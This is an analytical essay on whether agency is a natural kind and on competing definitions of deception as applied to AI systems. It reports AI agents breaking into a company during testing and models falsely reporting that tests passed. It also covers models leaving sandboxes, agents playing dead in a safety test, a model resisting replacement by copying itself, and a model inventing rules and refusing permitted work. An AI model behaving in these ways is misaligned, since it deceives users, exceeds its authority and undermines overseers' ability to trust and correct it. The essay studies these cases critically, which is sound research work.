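SJ Beard's deeper complaint, in *Agency is not a natural kind*, is that people treat agents as a fundamentally different sort of thing from everything else, and assume that a real agent would maximise a utility function. Every agent anyone has met then looks like an imperfect copy of this ideal, and advanced AI looks like the thing that will finally reach it. Beard accepts that agency is among the most useful concepts we have for predicting behaviour, but denies that it is a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is and not just what people find useful to group together.

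Grace's "pseudo-agent" is a good example of this vocabulary, even though she uses it to cast doubt on the case for danger. The term describes both people and robots by how far they are from being maximisers.

Beard argues that nobody has justified this ideal, because the standard defence assumes that an agent can rank any two options or count them as exactly equal. According to that defence, an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function will lose out in a series of trades. Suppose someone would rather be a good writer than a bad one, but has no settled preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. A trickster might persuade her to move from good writer to good lawyer, and then to bad writer. She can avoid this by refusing to give up her present career for anything that isn't strictly better, and she never has to rank law against writing. Shah showed that almost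 any behaviour maximises something, so it doesn't help the defence to say that her policy does too.

One reader objected that by some common standards agency is as natural a kind as many concepts in biology, and that maximising utility was never central to it. Another argued that agency is a rather natural concept because evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce it in anything that senses, moves and handles objects. A third worried that people would take a criticism of utility maximisers as a criticism of all talk about AI systems with goals. He added that companies have strong commercial reasons to build such systems, for instance to run a business, and that safety researchers can't prevent this by choosing another concept.

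Beard agreed that thinking in terms of goals helps people see how things could go wrong, and told a story in which the physicist Leo Szilard advised Manhattan Project workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice made them more careful without requiring them to believe that uranium wants anything. Describing uranium this way did not change how it behaved, but AI systems learn from what people write, so describing them as ruthless maximisers might help to make them so. This is possible, but Beard did not measure how large the effect might be.

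Beard's objection is effective against the argument that a system is an agent, that agents tend to become maximisers, and that the system will therefore seek power. It is much weaker against an argument based on specific properties, for example that the system models its off switch, compares plans that reach months ahead and can alter its own files. Whether a system has these properties does not depend on whether agency is a natural kind.

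### Why did the agents break in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

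That explanation requires more than the thermostat's sense of "goal". If having a goal only meant reliably ending up in some state, the break-in would fit both motives equally well, and METR would have had no choice to make between them. Saying that the agents broke in *to find out* about the scorer implies that they represented the scorer, expected to learn about it at Hugging Face, and chose the attack as a means. This attributes to them an instrumental goal, a model of the world, some planning, and the options needed to carry out the plan.

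METR's explanation does not require the agents to have had a utility function, a desire to survive or any aim that outlasted the test. They may have been as messy as Carlsmith's biscuit eater. So the incident counts against the hope that systems short of Grace's strong sense will cause no serious trouble. It also weakens Thorstad's appeal to chatbots' answers to moral questions, since a language model would probably condemn an unauthorised break-in if asked. But the incident is an example of Goal Pursuit, and METR's explanation does not imply that the agents would have sought power over humanity.

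Attributing a motive also produces testable predictions. If the agents broke into Hugging Face only to learn about the scorer, they should not break in when testers give them the scorer's code at the start. If they still do, they must be after something else.

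## Can a system without beliefs deceive?

METR explained the Hugging Face break-in by attributing a motive and a means to the agents, and deception seems to require a motive too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. A footballer can do this without words, by feinting. But biologists say that a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds, even though it has no intentions about them.

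People who write about deceptive machines disagree along the same lines, or don't define deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

### A fly in a wasp's stripes

Suppose a meadow contains 1,000 insects: 80 striped wasps, 20 harmless flies with the same stripes, and 900 harmless insects without stripes. Before a bird sees the next insect, the probability that it is a wasp is 0.08. Once the bird sees stripes, the probability rises to 80/100, or 0.8. If the insect is one of the flies, its stripes have made the false conclusion that it is a wasp ten times as probable.

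The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a theory of deception that would work even for bacteria. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2019) examines his definition closely. According to Skyrms, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. These probabilities describe the receiver's position, but the receiver doesn't need to have opinions. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends such signals systematically and this benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

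The mimic benefits if the bird leaves it alone, which the bird should do unless stings are very mild. If a meal is worth 1 to the bird and a sting is worth −c, attacking a striped insect brings 0.2 − 0.8c on average, which is a loss if c is more than 0.25. Mimicry also works only if mimics are fairly rare. With 320 mimics and 80 wasps, only one striped insect in five would be a wasp, and the bird should attack unless a sting is bad enough to outweigh four meals.

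This definition replaces intention with benefit. Fallis and Lewis explain that both conditions serve to exclude accidents. Misleading someone on purpose is not an accident, and neither is a misleading signal that benefits its sender, because natural selection or learning can keep the signal going. A cloud whose shadow looks like a hawk may frighten the same bird, but the cloud gains nothing and nobody would call it a deceiver. *Deception as mimicry* goes further and proposes that deception in general, including human deception, is a form of mimicry.

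### Three cups and three kinds of insect

Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but think Skyrms's version is too broad. They imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a spectator look under the third, which is empty. Her probabilities for the cups change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the ball is under the first cup, the false possibility that it is under the second has become more probable, so what she saw is misleading by Skyrms's rule. Yet she has learned something true and is closer to finding the ball. Fallis and Lewis therefore say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

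Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, similarly objects that Skyrms's account labels some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. Suppose a lifeguard has one red flag for both strong currents and jellyfish. On a day with only jellyfish, the flag still makes strong currents more probable. Swimmers in wetsuits, who could have gone in, stay on the beach, and the lifeguard has a quieter afternoon than if they had known the truth. This meets Skyrms's conditions for deception, but the lifeguard has hardly deceived anyone. The repair by Fallis and Lewis gets this case right, because the flag only rules out a safe sea.

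Unfortunately, the repair may also stop the striped fly from counting as deceptive. If we count three kinds of insect, the probabilities of a wasp, a mimic and a plain fly are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9 before the bird sees stripes, and 0.8, 0.2 and 0 afterwards. When the insect is a mimic, the stripes therefore make both the truth and the false alternative, a wasp, ten times as probable. They only rule out a plain fly, and a wasp is still four times as probable as a mimic. Fallis and Lewis reasoned this way about a firefly that imitates the mating signal of another species and eats the males that respond. They agreed that the signal *seems* deceptive, but concluded that it stops being deceptive once the two species have adapted to each other.

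*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post about this argument, compares it to an executive asking whether a lie is still a lie if everyone knows that people are lying. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis changed their account of what a signal means so that mimicry counts as misleading the receiver.

The striped fly example has a simpler defence. The bird only has to decide whether to attack, and a mimic is as good to eat as a plain fly, so it has no reason to count them separately. If we count only "wasp" and "harmless", the stripes lower the probability of "harmless", which is the truth, from 0.92 to 0.2. That is misleading by any reasonable measure. This defence does not work for the firefly, because a predator is much worse for a male looking for a mate than an empty patch of grass, so he has reason to count those two separately.

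### Benefit compared with what?

Skyrms measures the sender's benefit against what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which this comparison is not enough. In one situation, the sender gets 4 points from a misleading signal and would get nothing if the receiver knew the truth. But it could get 12 points by sending a signal that reveals nothing. Selection would favour that signal, so the sender's benefit doesn't explain why it sends the misleading one. The striped fly passes the stricter test of doing better than it would by revealing nothing, because birds would eat it if it were plain.

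The same point applies to machines. Suppose a thermostat's sensor sits above a warm cable, so the display shows 20 degrees when the room is at 17. The owner feels cold but assumes she is getting ill, so she keeps a thermostat she would otherwise have replaced. If staying on the wall counts as a benefit, the thermostat satisfies Skyrms's definition, because it regularly makes a falsehood more probable and benefits from this in a way that leaves her worse off.

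But the benefit does not explain the reading, since the cable would have the same effect even if the owner threw the thermostat away the next day, so the reading is a fault. The case would be different if a manufacturer kept copying whichever thermostat customers returned least often. Displays that made the heating seem better than it was could then spread without anyone intending it, much as stripes spread through a population of flies.

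### Two definitions for AI systems

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. They don't require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. For the purpose of reducing risk, they ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

In an appendix, they argue that nobody has to settle first whether AI systems have beliefs. On theories like Dennett's, some current systems may well have them. Other philosophers also require a special kind of mental representation. Others think that language models only play roles, but can still ask whether a model has learned to play deceptive ones. On any of these views, people can check whether a system's outputs leave its users with true or false beliefs.

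The words "as a means to" in Park and colleagues' definition are hard to apply. They count it as deception when language models repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because these models imitate text instead of aiming at the truth. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a model may repeat an error because it learned to, which is different from favouring a false statement because it will mislead someone. The definition seems to support this objection. A model that repeats the claim about knuckles imitates its training text equally well whether or not anyone believes it, so the user's false belief is not a means to anything.

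Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, base their definition on theories of animal signalling. It has six elements: a signaller, a receiver, a signal, the receiver's action, a benefit to the signaller, and time, since a deception may extend over many steps. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
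2. the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
3. the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's.

Chen and colleagues say that their definition does not presuppose mental states, but its third condition refers to the signaller's belief. Taken literally, this condition excludes the striped fly, which is odd for a definition derived from animal signals. The definition also counts some cases in which the receiver ends up with a true belief. If a dealer sells a painting as genuine while thinking it is a forgery, and it turns out to be genuine, the buyer's belief is true but differs from the dealer's. The dealer certainly *tried* to deceive her. For a signaller without beliefs, we could compare the receiver's belief with the facts instead, and the striped fly would then count as deceptive.

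Chen and colleagues are more helpful on how to tell deception from error. A language model may invent a scholarly reference, and the user may happen to like it. They count this as deception only if such signals become more likely when they benefit the model, recur in similar situations, and change what the receiver believes and does in ways that benefit the model. The faulty thermostat's high reading recurs and affects what its owner does, but it fails the first condition because it would be just as high if this did not benefit the thermostat.

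### Intention as a test of behaviour

Intentions seem even harder to find in a machine than beliefs. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what would change an agent's choice. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the car's destruction was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

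Ward had already published a formal definition of deception with other researchers, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A sender deceives a target about some proposition if:

1. the sender intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target falsely believes the proposition;
3. the sender does not believe it.

They define belief by behaviour too. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

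In their main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. An attacker sees whether the defender stands its ground or retreats, and wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for standing if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. If the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat, a weak defender gets 2 points for standing and 1 for retreating, so defenders always stand. The attacker then does well to hold back, because nine out of ten defenders that stand are strong.

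A weak defender that stands its ground satisfies all three conditions. It intends to prevent the attack, because it would retreat and get 3 points if the attacker were certain to hold back anyway. The attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. The defender does not believe that it is strong, because it would stand its ground either way.

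But by the same test, the defender doesn't believe that it is weak either. The third condition only requires the absence of a belief, so a stone would meet it too. Summerfield and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a deceiver must mislead another agent while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. They think researchers who can't show both should be careful about using the word "deception".

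The intention condition accounts for most of the cases that Ward's definition excludes, but the definition can still count an accident as deception. Suppose a driver flashes her lights to make an oncoming driver slow down for ice. He thinks she is warning him about a police check, and slows down only for that reason. She intended him to slow down, he falsely believes that there are police ahead, and she doesn't believe it. This meets all three conditions, although she was trying to tell him something true. The definition could exclude this case by also requiring the deceiver to intend the false belief.

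The definition is precise enough to program. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a routine that tries every possible situation in two small games and checks whether a policy deceives in any of them. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and the agents learned the best honest policies.

### Five cases

The faulty thermostat and the striped fly are two test cases for these definitions. A third is a car whose software detects the conditions of an official emissions test and makes the engine run cleaner than it does on the road.

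The fourth comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which describes training a system on people's judgments of what they see it do. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

In the fifth case, a language-model agent tells a user that her program has passed every test, although the agent's internal state represents that two tests failed. (This assumes that researchers can read the state correctly.)

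The verdicts below are judgments about how each definition applies. The columns are in the same order as the definitions above, and the first uses the stricter version of benefit.

| Case | Misleading signal that benefits the sender | False beliefs as a means to another outcome | Gain for a sender whose belief differs | Intended by a sender who doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty thermostat | no | no | no | no |
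| Striped fly | yes | yes, if selection counts | no, it has no belief | no |
| Emissions software alone | no | yes | no | no |
| Carmaker using the software | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot hand | yes | yes | unclear | training yes, finished hand probably not |
| Language-model agent | if it gains | if it is systematic and serves another outcome | if it gains | if it intends the user's decision |

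The thermostat and the fly both mislead regularly, but only the fly's signal exists because its effects benefit the fly. The robot hand is like the fly in this respect, since evaluators' approval reinforced placing the hand in front of the camera.

The difference between the fly and the carmaker is intention. The fly can't change its stripes, and would keep them even if birds were certain to leave it alone. The stripes might fade over many generations if they took energy to produce, but that would be a change in the population. An engineer who was sure that the car would pass anyway would have no reason to write the software.

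The belief condition in Chen and colleagues' definition excludes the fly, and it is the only condition that the language model clearly satisfies. But the model still may not be deceiving anyone. Its user may have asked for an example of a misleading test report, in which case the false statement does not mislead her. Or the model may have produced the statement by chance. Shkolnikov points out that language models often choose each piece of text partly at random, so a model can occasionally produce a falsehood even when it gives the truth a much higher probability.

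Comparing errors in both directions would help to rule out chance. Suppose the agent reports failed tests as passes in 30 per cent of cases, and passed tests as failures in 2 per cent. Random mistakes would not easily explain that difference. If both rates are 30 per cent, the agent is unreliable, but there is little sign that it prefers falsehoods that please the user. Shkolnikov proposes a comparison of this kind, between falsehoods that bring an advantage and those that don't.

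### Whose deception is the emissions software?

The software looks like the best example of a machine that deceives, because it behaves well only while someone is checking. It even meets Ward's criterion for believing that it is in a test, since it acts differently in a test than on the road. But that criterion is so easy to meet that a thermostat would also count as believing that the room is too cold.

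The software has no intention in Ward's sense. If the authorities promised to approve the car regardless of its emissions, the software would still switch to its cleaner setting during the test, because approval is not part of its rule. Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person who reads out a misleading script on someone else's instructions. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. The software is an even clearer case, because the person reading could notice that the script was false and refuse to continue.

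So if engineers wrote the rule to pass the test, the deception is theirs or their company's, much as the thermostat's goal belongs to its designers. We could also treat the company and its software together as the sender, which is the natural choice for the signalling definitions because the company benefits.

But perhaps nobody wrote the rule. Suppose a carmaker trains an engine controller by rewarding fuel economy and penalising failed emissions tests, and the controller learns to score well by running cleanly only under test conditions. Park and colleagues mention a similar case in a simpler setting, where AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test designed to eliminate the variants that copied themselves fastest.

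The trained controller would pollute as much as the one with the written rule, but no engineer would have intended to mislead the authorities. If cars passed the test whatever they emitted, training would no longer favour switching, but the finished controller would go on switching because its rule is fixed. The training process thus comes closer than the controller to meeting Ward's condition. It would therefore be wrong to rule out deception because no person intended it, or to infer that the controller is plotting against the inspectors.

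The company may still be to blame, for example if it noticed the difference on the road and kept selling the cars. Under Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit, a system can deceive in pursuit of someone else's goal, but only if it intends to mislead. A language-model agent might meet that condition, although the engine software doesn't.

### Harm and concealment

The main argument for broad definitions is that someone who breathes the exhaust is no better off if the software had no intentions. Park and colleagues write that debates about definitions will provide "little comfort" if AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust. Starace and colleagues take a similar approach, proposing safety levels for research on deceptive algorithms. These are modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, which depend on what a germ can do rather than what the researcher intends to do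 with it.

A broad definition still needs conditions that exclude faults and accidents. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of its runs, the program trades and doesn't admit it. An observer who judges each run separately would call those runs deceptive, although nothing in the program favours concealment. Park and colleagues avoid this result by requiring a systematic pattern, so a single transcript is rarely enough to show deception even in their broad sense.

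Under a broad definition, classifying something as deceptive does little to help us predict what will happen when someone finds a better way to detect the deception. The striped fly can't do anything if birds learn to recognise mimics by their wings. An inspector can catch the emissions software by measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road, but the carmaker's engineers may respond by programming the next version to recognise the measuring equipment.

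A second camera would expose the robot hand. But if the developers retrained it with two cameras, it might learn a position that is misleading from both angles. A system that intends to mislead and has other ways to do so may not need more training. If the language-model agent wants the user to think that her program works, and she asks to see the test results, it may edit the results file.

Fears about AI deception are largely about systems that find new ways to conceal things when people block the old ones. A narrow definition that requires intention gives us grounds to predict this behavior in a way that a definition based on benefit alone doesn't. Ward's account also lets experimenters test the prediction without examining the system's internals. They can guarantee the outcome that the system seems to want and see whether it stops misleading people.

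Experimenters have to get a language model to believe that the user will be satisfied whatever the model reports. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the model then reports the two failures, it may have lost its reason to lie, or it may be playing an honest assistant in a story about a satisfied user.

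## What do reports that AI models deceive show under each definition?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose its actions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authority and in telling users about the work it had done.

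Jain also said that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal story did not name them. So the public learned that deception had gone up, but not by how much or how OpenAI had measured it.

A model's false reports about its own work fit Park and colleagues' broad definition if they are systematic and serve a purpose, such as getting users to accept the work. They aren't enough to meet a definition that requires intention, because they could come from a trained habit. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Training that rewards finished tasks may also reward false reports that a task is finished.

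OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deception and to reward correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That training may well work if the deception is a habit, but a model that misleads people strategically might instead learn to be honest only when it expects someone to check.

### Figures that count something else

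Companies publish many figures that are easy to mistake for deception rates. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 0 per cent for the new model, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. These rates don't measure deception, because a model can go beyond its target openly, or stay within it and lie about what it did.

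The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate also fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. A hallucination is a confident falsehood, such as an invented reference, and may be an honest mistake. An honest mistake meets none of the definitions of deception, although it can do just as much damage to a user who relies on it.

Anthropic ran a larger test of boundary-crossing on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). A model could solve most of them only by going outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 went outside it in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

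That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Part of the fall could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. A few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

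Overall risk ratings are an even weaker measure of how often a model deceives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. That rating concerns how severe the harm could be, so a model could tell many small lies without changing it.

### What do honesty tests count?

Some tests, such as the widely used MASK, come closer to measuring deception. MASK checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure from a user or instructions. This excludes honest mistakes, because a model that is wrong about a date will give the same wrong date with or without pressure.

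An April headline, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), gave a single figure for honesty, but the article lists four kinds of measure, including MASK. If the 92 per cent came from MASK, the other 8 per cent would be cases in which the model contradicted itself under pressure. Those cases would not show whether it was trying to mislead anyone.

Anthropic defines honesty more broadly than MASK does. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists truthfulness, calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and non-deception, which means not creating false impressions through framing or other means. The model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every honesty measure. But a count of false statements would miss a false impression created using only true ones, such as when a model reports nine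 tests that passed and omits a tenth that failed.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a narrow definition, which requires a deliberate attempt to mislead, and measures intention and behaviour separately. Shkolnikov describes the experiment, in which models received rules about who could contact whom and had to say whether one person could reach another. If a model made more mistakes when a link was missing than when the chain was complete, the experimenters took this as a sign of hidden intention. They measured behaviour by comparing the model's answer with its later answer to a simpler question.

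The prompts gave the models no reason to lie, which is an advantage. But a model that says "yes" too often would produce the same imbalance, regardless of what anyone came to believe. The measure of intention detects a bias, which could have causes other than an intention to mislead.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of training meant to reduce scheming. They counted "covert actions". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* cites the study as evidence that modern training does not bring the rate of scheming down to zero. Summerfield and colleagues quote a common definition of scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". An action can be covert without being strategic, and even a covert, strategic action may serve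 a goal that the user supplied. So a count of covert actions is good evidence of concealment, which meets some broad definitions of deception if the concealment misleads someone and benefits the model. To show scheming, researchers also need evidence of why the model concealed its actions.

### Sabotage or caution?

In November 2026, users complained that Claude was deliberately sabotaging their work. The Russian article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) ("Anthropic denies that it trained Claude to sabotage users") gives Anthropic's explanation. Edwin Arbus, a company spokesman, said that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do.

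Anthropic's tests confirmed a problem with Mythos 5.2, which stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1.

Both sabotage and excessive caution would produce these counts of unfinished work. Stopping early is not deceptive under any definition unless it gives someone a false belief, for example if the model reports that a task is impossible while representing it as possible. Anthropic found that changing the instructions and surrounding software could reduce the early stops, which fits excessive caution quite well. The evidence against sabotage would be stronger if the model stopped just as often on tasks where stopping could serve no purpose.

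The same article describes a clearer case of concealment, though by the company rather than the model. In the first two days after releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic applied hidden restrictions to some requests about building advanced language models. Users saw no warning. Anthropic's ordinary safeguards pass requests to another model, but these restrictions did not. They affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic dropped them on 10 June, and Arbus called them a mistake. If a user took a restricted answer for the model's best effort, it was Anthropic that deceived them, much as the carmaker was responsible for the deception by its emissions software, and a test of the model's honesty would not have found it.

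### A dog that whines at the door

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* after trying to find reliable examples of AI deception. A deception detector is a method for recognising when a model is deceiving someone, perhaps from its internal state. Testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that these don't yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most.

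One scale for classifying deception is adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives *passively*, because it can't stop looking like a stick. An opossum that plays dead shows *conditioned* deception, a reflex triggered by the situation. A poker player who bluffs deceives *strategically*, because she acts on what she expects her opponent to believe and would act differently if she expected him to see through the bluff.

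A dog may whine to go out and then play in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner think that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. The owner could test this by looking sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, it has probably just learned a habit. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably also just learned a habit, since nothing suggests that it wants Alice to believe anything in particular.

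Smith and colleagues think reflexes can do harm, but they concentrate on strategic deception because developers can usually measure a reflex and train it away, while a strategic deceiver may work against the measurement. They also warn that a detector that works on reflexes may fail on strategies, because the two may have nothing in common inside the model.

Role-play makes it harder to label a false statement as deception. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. MASK would score this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely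 did for prompts from real products. They point out that the question itself may have made Gemini suspicious. Still, if Gemini took the scene for fiction, it was playing a part, as an actor does, and was not trying to deceive a President.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. The effect was weaker when they told it only to pretend to be Qwen. When it was playing a character from MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about itself. An experimenter who compared its answers before and after the prompt would record a lie, even though the model was mistaken.

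Behaviour alone does not reveal goals, which also makes it hard to tell what a language model believes. A dog that runs to the kitchen probably wants food, so it probably believes there is some there, but nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything. If a model only converses, observers also have no actions to compare with its words.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many do. If it writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly safe. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise the written statement of intent, and may miss a model that doesn't write one. Researchers can also train a model to lie, but they then face the original problem of checking whether it has acquired an intention or just a reflex.

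*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. This supports tests like MASK, which require a model to have beliefs that it can contradict. The problem with Qwen remains, because a belief that predicts behaviour well in one conversation can be gone in the next.

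### Washoe's water bird

Washoe, another chimpanzee from the sign-language experiments, once saw a swan and signed "water bird". People took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, but nobody had worked out how often such a pair would turn up by chance. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on scheming has the same weakness. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that the results don't justify.

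Their best-known anecdote is about GPT-4, which reportedly hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser. Even counts of hacks can be misleading. In the experiment in which o3 tried to rewrite the chessboard, the experimenters also classed some merely unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly.

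Their most useful complaint is about controls. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut down. When it sometimes keeps working, they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the shutdown result may show only that models waver between conflicting instructions, and may seem alarming because of the story around it.

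Retelling a report can remove the remaining context. In a 2025 lecture quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers were going to replace it. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". His listeners could not judge that conclusion without knowing what instructions the chatbot had received.

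A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments welcomed much of this, but replied that the need for controls depends on the purpose. An experiment on how *likely* a model is to misbehave is almost worthless without controls. Controls matter less for demonstrating that a model *can* do something sophisticated, if the behaviour is very unlikely to occur by chance. And a single lie is enough to disprove the claim that a model never lies.

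Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), discusses the "most concerning single example of deception-related behavior" that the company saw in training. One example can refute a claim that the model never deceives, but it can't show how often the model deceives.

The same researcher rejected the complaint about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals nothing about his own desires. The researcher answered that a role can have beliefs and desires too, and that users mostly meet one role, the helpful assistant. If that assistant lies, users have a problem, whatever the actor behind it is like. Another commenter added that nobody can define strategic deception without attributing mental states, so researchers should test such attributions rather than avoid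 them.

The reply works for the assistant role, but not for a secret agent that the experimenters invented, because few users will encounter that character. Summerfield and colleagues also didn't ask researchers to give up mental terms altogether. Their stricter standard for deception is the kind of test the commenter had in mind.

### A hundred false statements

The following case is invented. A model makes 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and the investigators somehow know the reason for each falsehood:

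- 50 are *errors*. Ten of these repeat popular misconceptions that the model picked up from its training text.
- 25 are *role-play*, spoken by characters in stories that users asked for.
- 20 come from a *trained habit*. The model says that it has double-checked its work, because the people who rated its answers in training preferred those that said so. It says this even to users who can see that it hasn't. In 12 of the cases, it gives the true answer if someone shows it the record in a new conversation and asks.
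- 5 are *strategic deception*. The model says that a program passed its tests, represents that it failed, and would admit the failure if the user were going to accept the program anyway.

| What the investigators count | Statements included | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | all 100 | 10% |
| Contradictions of the model's own answer elsewhere, as in MASK | 25 role-play, 12 habit, 5 strategic | 4.2% |
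| False beliefs as a means to another outcome, with misconceptions included as Park and colleagues do | 10 errors, 20 habit, 5 strategic | 3.5% |
| Misleading signals that benefit the sender | 20 habit, 5 strategic | 2.5% |
| Gain for a sender whose belief differs | 12 habit, 5 strategic | 1.7% |
| Intended by a sender who doesn't believe it | 5 strategic | 0.5% |

The highest rate is twenty times the lowest, although all the rates are correct and describe the same model. The rate also depends on the denominator. The five strategic lies are 0.5 per cent of all statements and 5 per cent of the false ones. If lying would have helped the model on only 20 occasions, the model lied on 25 per cent of those.

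Now suppose the developers retrain the model so that it no longer tells stories in character, but its strategic lies rise from 5 to 10. The number of contradictions falls from 42 to 22. The company could truthfully report that contradictions had almost halved, even though the most worrying kind of deception had doubled.

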